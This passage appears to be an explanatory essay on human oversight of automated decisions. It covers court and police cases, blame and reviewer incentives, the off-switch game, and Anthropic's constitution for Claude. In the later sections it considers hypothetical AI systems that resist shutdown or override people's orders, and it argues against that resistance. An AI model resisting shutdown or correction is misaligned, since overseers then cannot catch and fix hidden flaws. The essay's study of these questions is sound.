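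One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, in sentencing. The court knew the tool could be wrong or biased and relied on judges' discretion to deal with this. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if the score does change sentences, the court has to ask whether the tool is good enough to do so.

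Oversight rules can also let an agency promote an algorithm's accuracy but play down its role when criticized. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When critics objected, the agency called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said the investigation had failed, not the technology. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief and the companies had made the larger decision to use a tool known to be less accurate on Black faces in a mostly Black city.

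In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in the detective's position to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash. The car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a *moral crumple zone* protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator, who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. A physician who has two minutes for each renewal could easily end up in this position. If a wrong renewal harms a patient, the record will include her approval, but not the pace her employer set or the fact that most reviewers would have missed the same error.

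Green seems too strict when he says that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs many overrides or ignores something essential. An agency could reasonably keep a tool like Allegheny County's and have the screener consider the caller's account. Green himself cites the study of that tool and allows such combinations, provided that the agency tests them first.

Removing the reviewer also wouldn't make leaders take responsibility, because they could blame the software instead. Operators are sometimes at fault, and Green accepts that the Detroit investigators could have been more thorough. It is fair to blame a reviewer for not checking a decision if they had enough time, the relevant facts and real authority to say no, but much less fair if they had none of these.

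Green would keep human oversight but require agencies to justify in writing why they should use an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that their staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure, under which city departments need the city council's consent to use surveillance technology. Green's proposal would give people somebody to hold responsible for adopting an algorithm, whether or not a person checks each decision.

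His proposal also deals with a problem that no reviewer can solve. If a city shouldn't track its residents' faces at all, a reviewer who corrects every false match only makes the tracking work better. People can disagree about which uses are wrong in this way, but measuring accuracy can't settle the question.

### How blame changes decisions

People who fear blame may also decide differently. Albright studied a change in Kentucky's bail rules that makes it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Court staff were already calculating a risk score from 0 to 24 for each defendant and could tell the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. Judges could still require money bail by giving a brief reason,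 such as "flight risk".

After this law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who didn't have to pay rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, in data on about 131,000 cases. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. If judges cared only about the information in a recommendation, the law should have changed little, because most of them already knew the risk level.

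Some of this rise may have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law made them part of every discussion. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other 20%, she attributes most of the rise to the recommendation itself. Judges hardly needed a score to see that people accused of minor offences with no risk factors were low-risk, but the share of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

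Albright argues that the recommendation partly protected judges from blame. Judges risk blame for bad releases but rarely for needless detentions, which nobody can observe, and a judge who follows a lenient recommendation can share the blame for a bad release with the state. The results fit this account, but Albright did not measure blame directly. Judges may instead have treated the recommendation as a statement of what the legislature wanted, or may have followed it because that was easier than giving a reason for departing from it.

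If blame does matter this much, it can make reviewers override too rarely or too often. Suppose that accepting a wrong decision and overriding a correct one harm the patient equally, so that a reviewer should override whenever the AI is more likely wrong than right. If she gets five times as much blame for a wrong override as for accepting a wrong decision, the cost formula from earlier implies that she best protects herself by overriding only when she is at least 83% sure that the AI is wrong. If she instead gets five times as much blame for accepting a wrong decision, as someone in a moral crumple zone might, that threshold falls to 17%.

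Kentucky's judges could cite the legislature to defend following a machine's output, but the Detroit officers who did the same had no such protection. So we can't predict whether people will be too deferential or too suspicious just from knowing that they are formally responsible. An organisation can reduce both problems by judging reviewers on their record over many cases instead of on one bad outcome. It should also name the people who chose the system and set its thresholds, since they can fix a fault that a reviewer can only work around. In Kentucky, for example, the legislature chose a cutoff that recommended leniency in 90% of cases, when judges had been lenient in only 32%, and a judge deciding bail could not answer for that policy decision.

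### Why an AI might let people switch it off

People can only stop an AI if it doesn't prevent them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines when an AI would have reason to let them. In the paper's model, a robot aims to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

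Let $U$ be the action's value to the person, with 0 as the value of doing nothing. If the person knows $U$ and always chooses well, waiting is worth

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \geq \max(E[U], 0)$$

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do by itself. So waiting is never worse, and it is better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

For instance, suppose an agent is about to delete some old files. There is a 90% chance that the user wants this, in which case it is worth 10, and a 10% chance that the user still needs the files, in which case the value is −50:

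| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deletes the files at once | 4.0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Waits for a user who always chooses well | 9.0 |
| Waits for a user who stops half of the bad deletions and 20% of the good ones | 4.7 |
| Waits for a user who stops half of the bad deletions and 30% of the good ones | 3.8 |

The last two rows use the same arithmetic as review. Waiting for the user's approval gives better results if the user's catch rate is more than 1.8 times their false override rate. If the user stops too many good deletions, the agent gets better results by going ahead without asking.

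The advantage of waiting also shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the user wants the files gone, waiting for even a perfect user adds only 0.5 instead of 5. If it is completely sure, waiting adds nothing, even if it is wrong. The game therefore gives an uncertain AI a good reason to accept an off switch but offers little protection from an AI that is confidently wrong.

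Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* that if a person sometimes gives mistaken orders, a robot that works out what the person wants can do better than one that follows every order literally. For example, a traveller who likes aisle seats might click on "window" by mistake one time in ten. An obedient booking assistant would book the wrong seat each time, while one that had learned the traveller's preference from 50 earlier bookings could recognise the mistake and choose the aisle.

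An assistant that can override a person's orders needs a good model of what the person cares about. Suppose a traveller chooses a window seat because her small child likes to look out. If the assistant's model leaves out children, it will override a sensible order and rate the change as an improvement. Milli and colleagues found that performance suffers when a robot's model is wrong in this way, and they suggest that robots should sometimes disobey but err on the side of obedience.

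An AI can also refuse an order and still let people stop it. The assistant could decline to book the window seat and ask what the traveller meant, while still letting her cancel the booking or switch the assistant off. Most of the loss that Milli and colleagues identify comes from carrying out mistaken orders, so an AI that may refuse or ask can avoid much of it while leaving people in control.

### Accepting correction despite being confident

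Anthropic draws a similar line in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants the model to think and behave. Claude may disagree with people, including Anthropic, and may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. But it should not lie, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown or retraining to get its way. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to put these limits above its other ethical judgments, even when it is confident that the people correcting it are mistaken.

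Anthropic's reason for leaving decisions to humans is that training is imperfect. A model could have bad values or poor judgment that it hasn't detected, and people can't yet verify from outside whether this has happened. Claude's confidence doesn't help them much, because a model with a hidden flaw could be just as confident. Even if Claude has good evidence that it is right, the people responsible for it don't have that evidence and can't distinguish Claude from a confident but flawed model.

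Suppose 1,000 AI systems are each sure that an order to shut down is a mistake. 990 of them are right, and each would do 1 unit of good by resisting. The other ten have a flaw they can't detect, and each would do 1,000 units of harm by resisting. If all of them resist, they do 990 units of good and 10,000 units of harm, so it is better if none resist, even though 99% of them are right. Resisting would be the better policy only if fewer than about one in 1,000 of these confident systems were flawed.

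One objection is that this means accepting worse outcomes. In 990 of the 1,000 cases, people order a system to shut down when it should have kept running, and it complies. The loss could be much larger than 1 if, say, the system was about to prevent an accident. The people giving the order may also be careless or malicious.

Anthropic concedes that human control may sometimes make outcomes worse. It hopes the harm is small but says it may not be, and accepts it because it considers the alternative too dangerous while nobody can reliably check an AI's motives. Claude can still reduce the harm by explaining why it thinks an order is wrong. If someone has stolen Claude or is using it without authority, Anthropic wants it to stop helping them, but still not to deceive or fight them. Anthropic also expects to give Claude more freedom as verification methods improve.

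This is a reasonable answer as long as people can't tell sound systems from flawed ones and resistance by a flawed system could do great harm. The argument also depends on the overseers, since the power to stop a system protects nobody if the person holding it is reckless. That is a reason for outside checks on AI companies, but hardly a reason to let each model decide whose orders to stop count. The constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, but only tests can show whether Claude behaves that way.

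This argument assumes only that people need a way to intervene if an AI turns out to have a flaw, not that they make better decisions than the AI. It doesn't imply that a person should approve each of Claude's actions. An AI that never resists correction could work for hours without review.

### One flaw in thousands of decisions

A human mistake usually affects one case, but a fault in an AI system can affect every similar case it handles. Suppose a software update makes the AI in the running example misjudge patients who take a particular drug. This raises its errors from 1,000 to 1,500 per 100,000 decisions. After 10,000 decisions, someone notices that the AI has made the same mistake with 50 patients on the drug, and stops the system. People decide the next 1,000 cases with 95% accuracy while engineers repair the fault. The repaired system handles the remaining 89,000 cases.

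| | Errors in the final decisions |
|---|---|
| AI alone, fault never noticed | 1,500 |
| Usual reviewer checks every decision (*h* = 50%, *f* = 1%) | 1,735 |
| No case-by-case review, but people stop and repair the system | 1,090 |

The reviewer corrects 750 errors but overturns 985 correct decisions, so the overrides make outcomes worse even with the fault present. Stopping the system prevents 410 errors. It works better because one correct judgment about the system fixes hundreds of decisions, while an override fixes only one. It also relies on different evidence, the pattern across answers. A reviewer who knows that the AI is nearly always right might find any one of the 50 answers plausible, but 50 identical mistakes in a row would be hard to explain as chance.

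People can also stop a system fairly often when nothing is wrong and still prevent more errors than they cause. If they decide 1,000 cases themselves during a false alarm, they make about 50 errors where the AI would have made 10. Each false alarm adds about 40 errors, so it would take more than ten false alarms to cancel out the benefit of one justified stop. The case for stopping is weaker if people are much slower than the AI, because patients may then go without their medicine. An organisation that wants a usable off switch therefore needs staff who can take over, or at least a safe default such as a short extension of existing prescriptions.

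Being able to stop the system helps little if nobody notices the fault. In the example, someone had to compare the 50 cases, which could have come from an audit sample, appeals or pharmacists' complaints. A reviewer who sees one case at a time might never connect them, especially if several reviewers share the work. Whoever receives these reports also needs the authority to act on them quickly. If the fault had gone unnoticed until decision 90,000, stopping the system would have prevented only about 10 errors.
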